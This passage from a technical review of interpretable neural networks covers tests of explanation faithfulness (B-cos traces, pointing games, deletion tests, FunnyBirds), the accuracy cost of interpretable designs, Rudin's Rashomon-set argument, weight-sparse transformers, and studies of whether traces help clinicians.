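B-cos networks have the same problem. Böhle and colleagues treat the scaling factors as constants, which is a natural choice but not the only exact one. In a plain B-cos network, doubling all the inputs doubles the output. For any smooth function that scales like this, Euler's theorem guarantees that the ordinary gradient times the input also adds up to the output. The gradient includes the effect of the input on the scaling factors, which the B-cos trace leaves out.

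The earlier two-layer example, with the input (3, 4) and an output of 4.70, shows how much this matters:

| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos trace | 1.69 | 3.01 | 4.70 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 3.70 | 4.70 |
| Fall in output if the input is set to zero | 2.14 | 4.34 | 6.48 |

Both traces are complete and come from the same weights, but neither matches the effect of removing an input.

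Some researchers try to narrow the choice with further rules. In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) call an explanation faithful if it satisfies six axioms, and prove that B-cos traces do. One axiom is completeness, and another is symmetry, which requires equal credit for interchangeable inputs with equal values. Symmetry rules out the first two formulas for x₁x₂, but allows both the equal split and a split in proportion to size (2.4 and 3.6). None of the six axioms requires an input's contribution to equal the drop in output when that input is removed.

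A BagNet's sum over patches comes closer to this, because covering a region has the same effect whatever distant parts of the image show. Suppose four separate patches have scores of 13, −1, −1 and 1, which average to a logit of 3. If a grey square covers the first patch and the network gives grey a score of 1, the logit falls by (13 − 1)/4 = 3. This is slightly less than the patch's contribution of 13/4 = 3.25, but the drop is easy to predict if the score for grey is known.

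### The grid pointing game

Böhle and colleagues tested their traces on images where they knew the location of each class. They took images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, and arranged nine from different classes in a 3 × 3 grid. For each class, they measured the share of positive contributions that fell inside that class's image. A trace spread evenly over the grid would score 11%.

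Over 500 such grids, the B-cos ResNet-50's built-in explanation scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. About half of the 63.3-point gap between the highest and lowest scores therefore comes from changing the network and half from changing the explanation.

All 11 B-cos CNNs in the standard test scored between 85.6% and 93.4%. More accurate networks did not always score higher. The longer training recipe made the ResNet-50 more accurate but lowered its score in the game to 86.2%, and the B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny scored only 69.6%.

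The game is good at exposing maps that highlight the same striking objects whatever the class. But it favours local networks, because it assumes that the network processes each image in the grid independently. If a network with wide receptive fields used a neighbouring image as context, a faithful trace would show this and lose points.

Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that small contributions from the other images may be faithful even though they lower the score in the game. The scores improved when they counted only the 2.5% of pixels with the largest contributions. This improvement shows that the strongest evidence was in the right place, but counting only those pixels also makes the test easier.

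Vision transformers are less suited to the game because their attention layers connect all the images in a grid, and they were not trained on such grids. The team therefore used 2 × 2 grids and ran the transformers on one image-sized window at a time. The B-cos ViT-Base scored 74.6%, compared with 25% for an evenly spread trace. Adding four convolutional layers in front raised the score to 86.5%. Both traces were computed the same way, so the score depends heavily on the network.

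Tests against doctors' markings, in which the sparse BagNet did well, can penalise a faithful map in the same way.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion tests, such as the one on FaCT's concepts, remove features or pixels in order of their contributions and measure how quickly the class's score falls. An insertion test starts with a blank or noisy image and adds pixels in the same order. If the score changes quickly in either test, the pixels with the largest contributions matter to the network.

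One weakness is that the altered images are unlike the training data. A photograph full of grey squares contains edges that ordinary photographs lack, and the network may respond to those edges rather than to the loss of content. The result can also depend on whether the tester fills the gaps with grey, black or noise.

Interactions between inputs cause another problem. In the example f = x₁x₂, removing either input brings the output to zero, so the test cannot show which of the exact traces is better. With f = max(x₁, x₂) at (3, 3), removing one input changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 3 to 0. Removing inputs one at a time would therefore make both look irrelevant. Brendel and Bethge found more interactions between distant image parts in deeper and more accurate CNNs, so single deletions describe those networks less well.

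Some researchers remove the highlighted features from the images and retrain the network on the result, so that it is no longer tested on gaps it never saw in training. But the retrained network may learn to use other features, and its accuracy is then better evidence of what information remains in the images than of how the original network worked.

Different tests of faithfulness can also give different results. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) applied two post-hoc methods to 90 versions of three ordinary CNNs, saved at different stages of training. For CRAFT, the concept-based method, deletion and retraining scores rose with accuracy in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. A third measure, the correlation between importance and the effect of removal, showed no consistent trend.

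Göller and colleagues also used randomisation tests, which replace learned weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. For CRAFT, these scores got worse as accuracy rose, while the deletion scores got better. For Grad-CAM, the randomisation scores were near zero throughout. This would normally be an excellent result, but the team attributes it to a flaw in the measures and concludes that they are unsuitable for Grad-CAM. Reporting only one test can therefore make a method look better or worse than another test would.

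Prototype networks show a similar disagreement when researchers change the pixels outside a highlighted box. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on an earlier design, InfoDisent, and on their own network, which adds a fixed list of prototypes to an unchanged, trained encoder. InfoDisent's prototype scores fell by only 0.11%, but its accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 67.2%. ProtoQuant's accuracy barely changed with a transformer encoder (85.2% to 84.9%) and fell by 1.7 points with a ConvNeXt-Tiny. ProtoQuant's boxes still moved noticeably, which Janusz and colleagues blame on the way current methods draw them.

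### Artificial birds with known parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* dataset so that they could remove a part, such as a beak, from a test image without showing the network anything unusual. They designed several beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of these as species. The computer-drawn birds appear from varying viewpoints and with random background objects. In half of the 50,000 training images, the team removed a random number of parts and accepted as correct every species that matched the remaining ones.

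To compare heatmaps with prototypes, the team converts every explanation into an importance score for each part. It then measures three things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Deciding parts:** whether the explanation picks out the parts that determine the prediction and leaves out the rest. The paper calls this completeness, but it has nothing to do with contributions adding up.
- **Ranking:** whether the importance scores rank the parts in the same order as the effects of removing them. No correlation gives 0.5.
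- **Contrast:** whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each. Guessing gives 0.5.

The overall score is the average of the three. Later studies have added newer designs. Wolf and colleagues' network, SIC, uses a B-cos encoder to compare an image with a few training images per class. In *Tell me why* (2025), Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues tested their own prototype network, ProtoFM, alongside PIP-Net, ProtoViT and ST-ProtoPNet, an extension of ProtoPNet. X-DNN in the table is a ResNet-50 without biases.

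| Network | Explanation | Deciding parts | Ranking | Contrast | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| SIC (2025) | Built in | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ProtoFM (2025) | Built in | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | Built in | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ProtoViT | Built in | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
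| ProtoQuant (2026) | Built in | – | – | – | 0.73 |
| InfoDisent | Built in | – | – | – | 0.68 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | Built in | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| ProtoPNet | Built in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| PIP-Net | Built in | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

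Turbé and colleagues conclude that ProtoFM, with an overall score of 0.92, beats all 24 combinations in the original study, but their average adds accuracy and independence from the background to the original three measures. BagNet scores 0.94 on all five measures, and ProtoFM scores 0.88 on the original three. ProtoQuant, the newest of these designs, beats the two prototype networks that Janusz and colleagues compared it with, but not the best older designs.

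When Hesse and colleagues trained networks twice, the overall score changed by up to 0.039, so small differences in the table mean little and the top three are practically tied. A built-in explanation does not guarantee a better score. An ordinary VGG-16 with Grad-CAM scored better than the B-cos ResNet-50, although the B-cos network scored better than the post-hoc methods tested on an ordinary ResNet-50.

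The ranking scores are the weakest part of almost every result. On an ordinary rank correlation scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, BagNet's 0.76 becomes 0.52 and the B-cos network's 0.69 becomes 0.38. ProtoPNet's correlation is −0.52, so it tended to rank important parts below unimportant ones. An exact trace can score badly here because a part's contribution to the output need not match the effect of removing that part. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a single heatmap may be too crude a summary of the network.

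ProtoPNet's matches were also poor. Of 1,000 matched patches, only 51% touched the same body part as the prototype, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird. PIP-Net's prototypes look convincing because they consistently appeared on the same body parts, but they did not highlight the parts that distinguish species.

In ProtoViT, an average of 504 prototypes contributed to a prediction. Prototype networks usually display only three or four, and Turbé and colleagues found that these often explain less than half of the score. They recommend printing the share explained next to the prototypes, since readers may otherwise mistake a small part of the trace for all of it.

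The benchmark suits BagNets because one can identify each species from its separate parts, whatever their arrangement, and because the ranking test assumes that each part has its own effect. Hesse and colleagues also warn against close comparisons between different types of explanation, because the result depends on how one converts boxes or heatmaps into scores for parts. Good results on cartoon birds don't show that a trace will be reliable on X-rays. *FunnyNodules* (2025), one attempt to bring such controlled tests closer to medicine, describes an artificial medical dataset. It demonstrates the dataset on prototype and concept networks but doesn't tune them enough to rank them.

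### Classifying only what a mask leaves visible

Another approach builds the deletion test into the network. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train one network to draw a mask and a ResNet-18 to classify what the mask leaves visible. The mask M has a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) for each pixel, and the classifier receives

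M × image + (1 − M) × noise.

The noise has the same average and spread as the image. Images containing this noise are used throughout the classifier's training, so they are not outside its training distribution. The visible content is sufficient for the prediction because the classifier received nothing else from the image.

Training has to force the mask to hide part of the image. Without a penalty for large masks, the masks on CIFAR-100 became almost completely white, so the classifier received nearly the whole image. The full method also rewards smooth masks and trains the classifier to produce similar features with and without the mask, so the same classifier can also make predictions from whole images.

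| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Whole image | Masked image | Accuracy cost with mask (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% | 2.2 |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 0.7 |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 2.1 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 0.6 |

The small losses in accuracy on medical images are less impressive than they look, because a mask can satisfy the penalty by hiding the large black background and little of the body. Formby and colleagues report this problem especially for ultrasound, where the masks often just kept the centre of the scan.

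When the model predicts from the whole image, its design no longer guarantees sufficiency, so the team ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 ImageNet photographs. They compared the masks with Occlusion, a post-hoc method that covers one region at a time and measures the change in the output. The masks did better on deletion (16.0 against 18.7, where lower is better) and about equally well on insertion (57.5 against 57.2, where higher is better). Occlusion was better at finding the most important pixels, since its curves changed faster over roughly the first 20% of pixels.

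The masks did improve accuracy when the team placed objects on new backgrounds, from 57.2% with the ordinary network to 60.0%. The team also suggests comparing the masked and unmasked predictions for each image. If they differ, something outside the visible region affected the unmasked prediction, and a person should check the image.

Sufficiency is a limited guarantee, however, because the whole image is also sufficient. The average mask value on the ImageNet photographs was about 0.5, so much of each image remained visible. Other regions might also have been sufficient, and the mask does not show how the ResNet-18 used the visible pixels.

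The guarantee also covers only the classifier, because the network that draws the mask takes the whole image as input. That network could recognise a fish from the angler's hands, then hide the hands and leave only the fish visible. The classifier would then use only the fish, but the mask would depend on the hands.

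## How large the accuracy cost is and whether it is necessary

Compared with their baselines, the networks described so far range from 5.8 percentage points less accurate to an average of 2.9 points more accurate. In the table, a positive number means the interpretable network was less accurate than its baseline.

| Interpretable network | Dataset | Baseline | Accuracy cost (points) | Was training matched? |
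|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTE-CAM | Retinal photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.0 | Yes, same trained weights |
| Sparse BagNet | Retinal photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.8 | Yes |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet (five highest scores) | ResNet-50 | 5.3 | Similar recipe, published baseline |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.2 | No, published baseline |
| B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 5.0 | No, published baseline |
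| B-cos ViT-Base | ImageNet | ViT-Base | 0.9 | Yes |
| VGG-16 with one part per filter | Six animals | VGG-16 | −1.9 | No, one extra layer |
| Concept bottleneck, distilled | 100 ImageNet classes | Linear classifier | 5.8 | Same image features |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | DenseNet-161 | 2.1 | Same cropped photographs |
| OPAL | Average over five datasets | Nine CNNs | −2.9 | Yes, but the recipe suited the baselines badly |
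| EEG-CosNet | Clinical EEG | DeepConvNet | 2.0 | No, copied baseline |
| EEG-CosNet | Clinical EEG | EEG-InvNet | 2.9 | Same data, distilled from the baseline |
| xEEGNet | EEG in dementia | ShallowConvNet | 1.5 (median) | Same 50 splits |

Even where training was matched, the loss in accuracy varies widely because the designs restrict different parts of the network. Djoumessi and Berens's TTE-CAM only changes the order of two sums, whereas a BagNet limits how much of the image each unit can depend on.

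### What distorts the comparisons

Some baselines come from other papers. Schirrmeister and Ball took the accuracies of four ordinary networks from *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* (2020), including 84.1% for ShallowConvNet. *ERIA* (2026), which describes an AI agent for EEG reporting, supports that figure with 84.4% for the same design on a later version of the corpus, but *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a benchmark of EEG networks, gives only 79.8%. EEG-CosNet is 1.5 points less accurate than ShallowConvNet if the copied figure is used, but 2.8 points more accurate if the benchmark's is. Copying a baseline is risky because papers may prepare the data or calculate accuracy differently, which may explain the benchmark's lower figure.

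A training recipe can also favour one of the models being compared. ConvNeXt's recipe probably inflates the accuracy loss of its B-cos version, and OPAL's shared recipe may explain much of its gain.

ProtoPNet's accuracy loss can depend heavily on how it is trained. Chen and colleagues found it 3.1 points less accurate than an ordinary network on bird photographs, using a ResNet-34. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) used the same encoder and dataset and reported 79.1% for the ordinary network and 66.4% for ProtoPNet, a loss of 12.7 points. Both results are averages over several runs, so one unlucky run does not explain the difference. ProtoPNet is trained in several stages, which is harder to get right than ordinary training, and the teams may also have prepared the photographs differently.

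Pretraining causes a similar problem. An ordinary network can start from published weights, but there may be none for a network with new kinds of layers. If only the ordinary network is pretrained, part of the difference in accuracy comes from pretraining. Unequal training can also favor the interpretable network, as with the converted B-cos networks, which had more training than their baselines.

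The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the choice of datasets. OPAL's gain came mostly from the bird and car datasets, and researchers tried BagNets on retinopathy because the disease's lesions suit that architecture. Such results are weak evidence of how much accuracy interpretable networks lose on a task chosen at random.

A small drop in accuracy can hide a larger drop in the share of diseased cases detected. On retinal photographs, the sparse BagNet's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but the share of diseased eyes it detected fell by 5.6 points. Accuracy also depends on the threshold at which a score counts as "diseased", whereas AUC does not. In *NeuroAtlas* (2026), another EEG benchmark, the AUC and the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of the same model typically differed by 0.05–0.11. A badly placed threshold could therefore create or hide a difference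 in accuracy of a few points.

A fair comparison between an interpretable network and an ordinary one uses the same data, pretraining and tuning effort for both. It repeats training with several random seeds and reports AUC and sensitivity as well as accuracy. It should also include the best ordinary network available, because a user could choose that network instead, and the gap to the matched baseline measures only the performance lost to the interpretable design.

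### How much of a gap could be chance

Small test sets add random error. If a network classifies each of n independent recordings correctly with probability p, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For EEG-CosNet, with 82.6% accuracy on 276 recordings, this is

√(0.826 × 0.174 / 276) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 87%, which includes the accuracies of all the networks that Schirrmeister and Ball compared with it.

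This calculation assumes that accuracy is the percentage of recordings classified correctly. Schirrmeister and Ball do not say whether it is, and their networks classify two-second windows, 60 per recording. But the published figures match whole numbers of recordings out of 276. An accuracy of 82.6% is 228 recordings, and EEG-InvNet's 85.5% is 236. The two accuracies on slow activity (75.0% and 75.4%) and the 88.8% agreement between the networks also match. Only about 28% of percentages with one decimal place do, so five matches would happen by chance about once in 600 times.

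Other studies count segments. *NeurIPT* (2025), for example, treats every 10-second segment of this corpus as an independent sample. The formula would give a standard error of only 0.3 points for 16,560 two-second windows, which is far too small because windows from the same recording resemble each other and share a label. That label may not suit every window, because clinicians label a whole session and may call it abnormal because of a few isolated waveforms, as *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification* (2023) points out. Recordings are not fully independent either, since the corpus contains 2,993 recordings from 2,329 patients.

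The gap of 2.9 points between EEG-CosNet and EEG-InvNet corresponds to eight recordings. The standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points if the networks had been tested on separate sets of recordings, but both classified the same ones, so a paired test is more precise. It compares how often each network was right when the two disagreed. They disagreed on 11.2% of the test data, or about 31 recordings, which gives a standard error of about √31/276, or 2.0 points. If the networks were equally accurate, a gap of eight or more recordings would occur about 15% of the time.

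This is only a rough test because the published counts are slightly inconsistent. If 31 disagreements produced a lead of eight, EEG-InvNet would have been right on 19.5 of them, which is impossible, so at least one figure must come from a different run or a different way of counting. An exact test needs both networks' predictions for every recording. Exact tests against the copied baselines would also need the baselines' predictions for every recording.

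The paired 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 7. The gap could therefore be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a large loss, so they don't show that interpretability leaves accuracy unchanged.

Many studies of medical images use too few test images to detect small differences in accuracy reliably. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 126 classification papers from a leading conference. Among those with a separate test set, the median size was 500 images, and the typical difference in accuracy between methods was 1 percentage point. Showing a difference that small reliably would take at least eight times as many images. Only 13% of the papers tested for statistical significance. The team estimated that in 86% of the papers, the method reported as best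 had more than a 5% chance of being no better than the runner-up. They had to estimate how often two models are right on the same images, because papers rarely report it.

Those papers claimed that a new method was better, whereas researchers who build interpretable networks often want to show that theirs is no worse. A small test set makes that easy, because even a real loss of accuracy will not be statistically significant.

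### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that making a model interpretable necessarily reduces its accuracy. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, but if the explanation matches only 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which explanations are wrong. For decisions about health or prison, Rudin therefore prefers an inherently interpretable model if one exists with similar accuracy.

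Rudin argues that such a model usually exists for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of earlier offences. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

Interpretability can raise accuracy, because it helps people find and fix errors in the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset, but improved much more when the team interpreted the results and reprocessed the data. The evidence from image networks is mixed. A BagNet's map showed that the network used fingers as evidence for a tench, but ProtoPNet's explanations did not show that the network was using JPEG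 compression to recognise birds.

Rudin proposes that regulators could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, but only if the organisation made a serious attempt to build one.

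The statistician Leo Breiman took the opposing view in 2001, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman seems to have considered only linear models and trees built by a 1984 algorithm, which does not search for the best tree. Modern computers can find small trees that are much more accurate.

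### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theoretical argument uses another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all models in a given class whose loss is within a small margin of the best:

loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε.

If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose a model has two weights, each between 0 and 1, and counts as simple if both are multiples of 0.1. The simple models then form a grid, and every possible model is within about 0.071 of one of them. A Rashomon set that contains a disc of radius 0.08 must therefore include a simple model, while a disc of radius 0.01 may fall between the grid points.

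The example also shows that the simple models must be spread throughout the space. If they all lay along one edge of the square, even a large disc in the middle could miss them.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the set of near-best models is often large for tables of data about health, lending or crime. Outcomes in these areas are noisy, so two people with identical records may have different outcomes. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, which leads analysts to choose a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class then perform almost as well as the best one.

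The argument implies that an accurate simple model probably exists, but it gives no method for finding one, which can be computationally hard. It is also hard to check beforehand whether such a model exists. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which sets out the formal theory, describes the true Rashomon set as practically unmeasurable.

### Does the argument extend to images and brain signals?

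Rudin's 2025 paper acknowledges that the Rashomon effect may be weaker when labels are not noisy. Its example is computer vision, where complex neural networks dominate, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. But *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) says the effect is also generally large when the classes are far apart in feature space.

Medical recordings fall between tabular data and clear photographs in how noisy they are. *Scope and Arbitration* cites a proposed limit of about 90% accuracy on the clinical EEG corpus, based on how often experts agree. This limit is uncertain because the corpus's own description reports agreement of 97–100%. Noise would help explain why xEEGNet, with 168 weights, did about as well as a network with 34,803, but so would a small dataset, which has too little information to train the larger network well.

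The second condition is harder to meet for images. With tabular data, a small model can use the original columns, which already have meaning. An image network has to build its features from pixels, and an interpretable design limits which features it can build or how it can combine them. Even if many ResNets are accurate, a BagNet will not match them when the diagnosis depends on combinations of signs far apart in the image, so the design has to fit the task.

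Rudin (2018) recognises that images need their own definition of interpretability, and offers ProtoPNet as evidence that a network can be interpretable and about as accurate as the original. Later results weaken this example, because Boubekki and Clemmensen measured a 12.7-point drop in accuracy and ProtoPNet's encoder is still opaque.

Boubekki and Clemmensen also tested how much accuracy falls as an explanation covers more of the network. They kept a trained ResNet-34 fixed and found prototypes for each class with k-means, which groups similar vectors and represents each group by its average. Comparing the pooled features of the whole image with these prototypes gave 78.6% accuracy on birds, 0.5 points below the ordinary classifier. Comparing each cell of the last feature maps gave 75.2%. Including features from the last three blocks of layers produced more detailed maps but lowered accuracy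 to 52.8%. The ordinary network computes its answer from these features, so they contain the necessary information, but this simple classifier cannot use it.

Other recent results support both sides. In *IViT*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted QPM's approach, which gives each class a short list of features, to a vision transformer for classifying six skin diseases. It reached 93.80% accuracy, only 0.21 points below the ordinary network. The concept bottleneck models of Tapli and colleagues lost much more accuracy on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scenes. Even with distillation, they reached 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for a linear classifier on the same features. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off exists, partly because there is no objective measure of interpretability. The losses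 of 0.21 and 11.9 points come from models that are interpretable in different ways, so without such a measure they can't be compared directly.

### Distillation and scale

Distillation recovers only part of the accuracy lost in Tapli and colleagues' models. It gives the student network better targets but does not increase the network's capacity to represent them. It closed about a third of the gap to the linear classifier on 100 ImageNet classes, and 1.8 of 13.7 points on Places365.

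A stronger encoder also made the gap smaller in percentage points, but the relative increase in errors hardly changed. With the best concept scores for each encoder, the bottleneck was 1.2 points less accurate than the linear classifier on a ResNet-50 and 0.4 points less accurate on Perception Encoder, a newer and more accurate vision network. Because the linear classifier made fewer errors on Perception Encoder, the bottleneck still made about 12% more errors there, compared with about 14% more on the ResNet-50.

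Larger networks do not reliably lose less accuracy. The loss shrank with size among B-cos vision transformers, but among B-cos CNNs, ResNet-152 lost more than ResNet-50.

Language models provide a clearer test of scale. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a person would need to follow only a few connections for each unit.

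The team then removed as many units as it could without stopping the model from doing a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining units and connections are called a circuit. Averaged over 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error on code. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and nine connections.

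The team also used one circuit to predict a failure. The model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the team expected a very long list to dilute the average. Long lists did cause errors in the full model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

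Later work has extended the approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active units instead of the number of weights, and finds that moderately wider layers can make up for extreme sparsity. But weight-sparse models are still limited in size and still need extra computation, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026).

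In image networks too, extra computation can make up for some of the accuracy lost to interpretability. A B-cos ResNet-50 with long training is more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 with modest training. But the ordinary network gains even more from long training, so the B-cos network is still less accurate when both are trained for long.

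## Whether traces help clinicians decide

The accuracy comparisons so far cover networks working alone. In a clinic, a doctor usually makes the final decision, so a slightly less accurate network could still improve care if its traces help the doctor catch its mistakes. How doctors use traces also matters for Rudin's argument, because a faithful explanation protects patients only if clinicians respond to it correctly.

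### Trust and reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is how far the system influences a person's decisions. Neither is good in itself, because a clinician should accept a network's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Following wrong outputs is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is called under-reliance.

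A heatmap can increase a clinician's trust in a network while making the clinician's decisions worse. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 75 of 100 patients. A clinician who accepts 70 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is right 85 times, compared with 75 for one who accepts every answer. If, after seeing a reassuring heatmap, the first clinician accepts 74 of the correct answers but also 20 of the wrong ones, they agree with the network in 94 cases instead of 80 but are right only 79 times.

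A study therefore has to measure clinicians' decisions and show some of them the prediction without the explanation. Otherwise the benefit of a good prediction looks like a benefit of the explanation.

### Ophthalmologists with a sparse BagNet

Djoumessi and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 with their sparse BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of a retinal photograph. Six ophthalmologists, including three co-authors, judged whether photographs showed diabetic retinopathy of any severity. In the first task they had no help. In the second they saw the network's prediction and its confidence, and in the third they also saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the strongest evidence.

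Each task used 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, eyes with mild disease and eyes with moderate disease. The team chose them so that the network was right on 15 of each 20, an accuracy of 75%. Its accuracy on ordinary test images is 90.6%, so the readers saw far more errors than they would in practice.

| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
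| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The predictions raised the ophthalmologists' accuracy by 14.7 points, and the boxes added another 2.8, or about ten more correct answers out of 360. Two-thirds of the eyes were diseased, so a reader who always answered "diseased" would have scored 66.7%, more than the ophthalmologists scored alone. A reader who always copied the network would have scored 75%, about the same as the ophthalmologists who saw its predictions. With the boxes, the ophthalmologists did slightly better than the network, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy (74.1–82.5%) includes the network's 75%.

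The boxes may have helped more with mild disease. Accuracy rose from 61.7% with the prediction alone to 73.3% with the boxes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations were most effective for difficult decisions, because only the version with boxes was significantly better than no help. That comparison doesn't show that the boxes improved on the prediction alone. The analysis also treats all 360 answers in a task as independent, although they came from only six people, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

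The evidence for speed is stronger. The boxes cut the time per image by about a quarter compared with either of the other tasks (p < 0.0001 for both). Practice could explain some of this if everyone did the tasks in the same order, but the readers did not get faster between the first task and the second. The boxes probably saved time by showing the ophthalmologists where to look. If so, boxes from a separate program that detects lesions might have worked as well. The study tested neither such boxes nor heatmaps from a post-hoc method, so it cannot show that clinicians benefit from having the explanation built in.

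When the network was wrong, the team found no significant effect of either kind of help on accuracy. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each task had only 90 such answers. The margin of error on a difference between two tasks is therefore up to about 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a 10-point drop in accuracy. The readers were also faster on these images with the boxes than with the prediction alone, though more time might have been useful.

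A box can correctly mark an abnormality and still support a wrong diagnosis. Two clinicians examined 30 photographs that the network had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The boxes typically contained abnormalities linked to retinopathy, such as small bulges in blood vessels, but these were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Other boxes contained marks with unrelated causes. A reader who checks only whether the boxes contain something suspicious would accept many of these errors.

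### Non-experts with ProtoPMed-EEG

A prototype network for intensive care produced a larger gain in accuracy. Doctors there monitor unconscious patients with EEG because seizures can damage the brain without visible symptoms. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) introduces the network, ProtoPMed-EEG, which was built to distinguish seizures, four rhythmic or periodic patterns that can resemble them, and everything else.

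The network compares a new recording with prototypes, which are whole EEG samples from real patients. Some prototypes belong to two classes, because many recordings fall between a seizure and a milder pattern. To score a class, the network multiplies each prototype's similarity to the recording by a learned weight and adds up the results. In one published example, a prototype with a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430 contributes 0.392. As in ProtoPNet, the trace is exact only for this last step. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician still has to guess which qualities of the two recordings led the network to rate them as similar.

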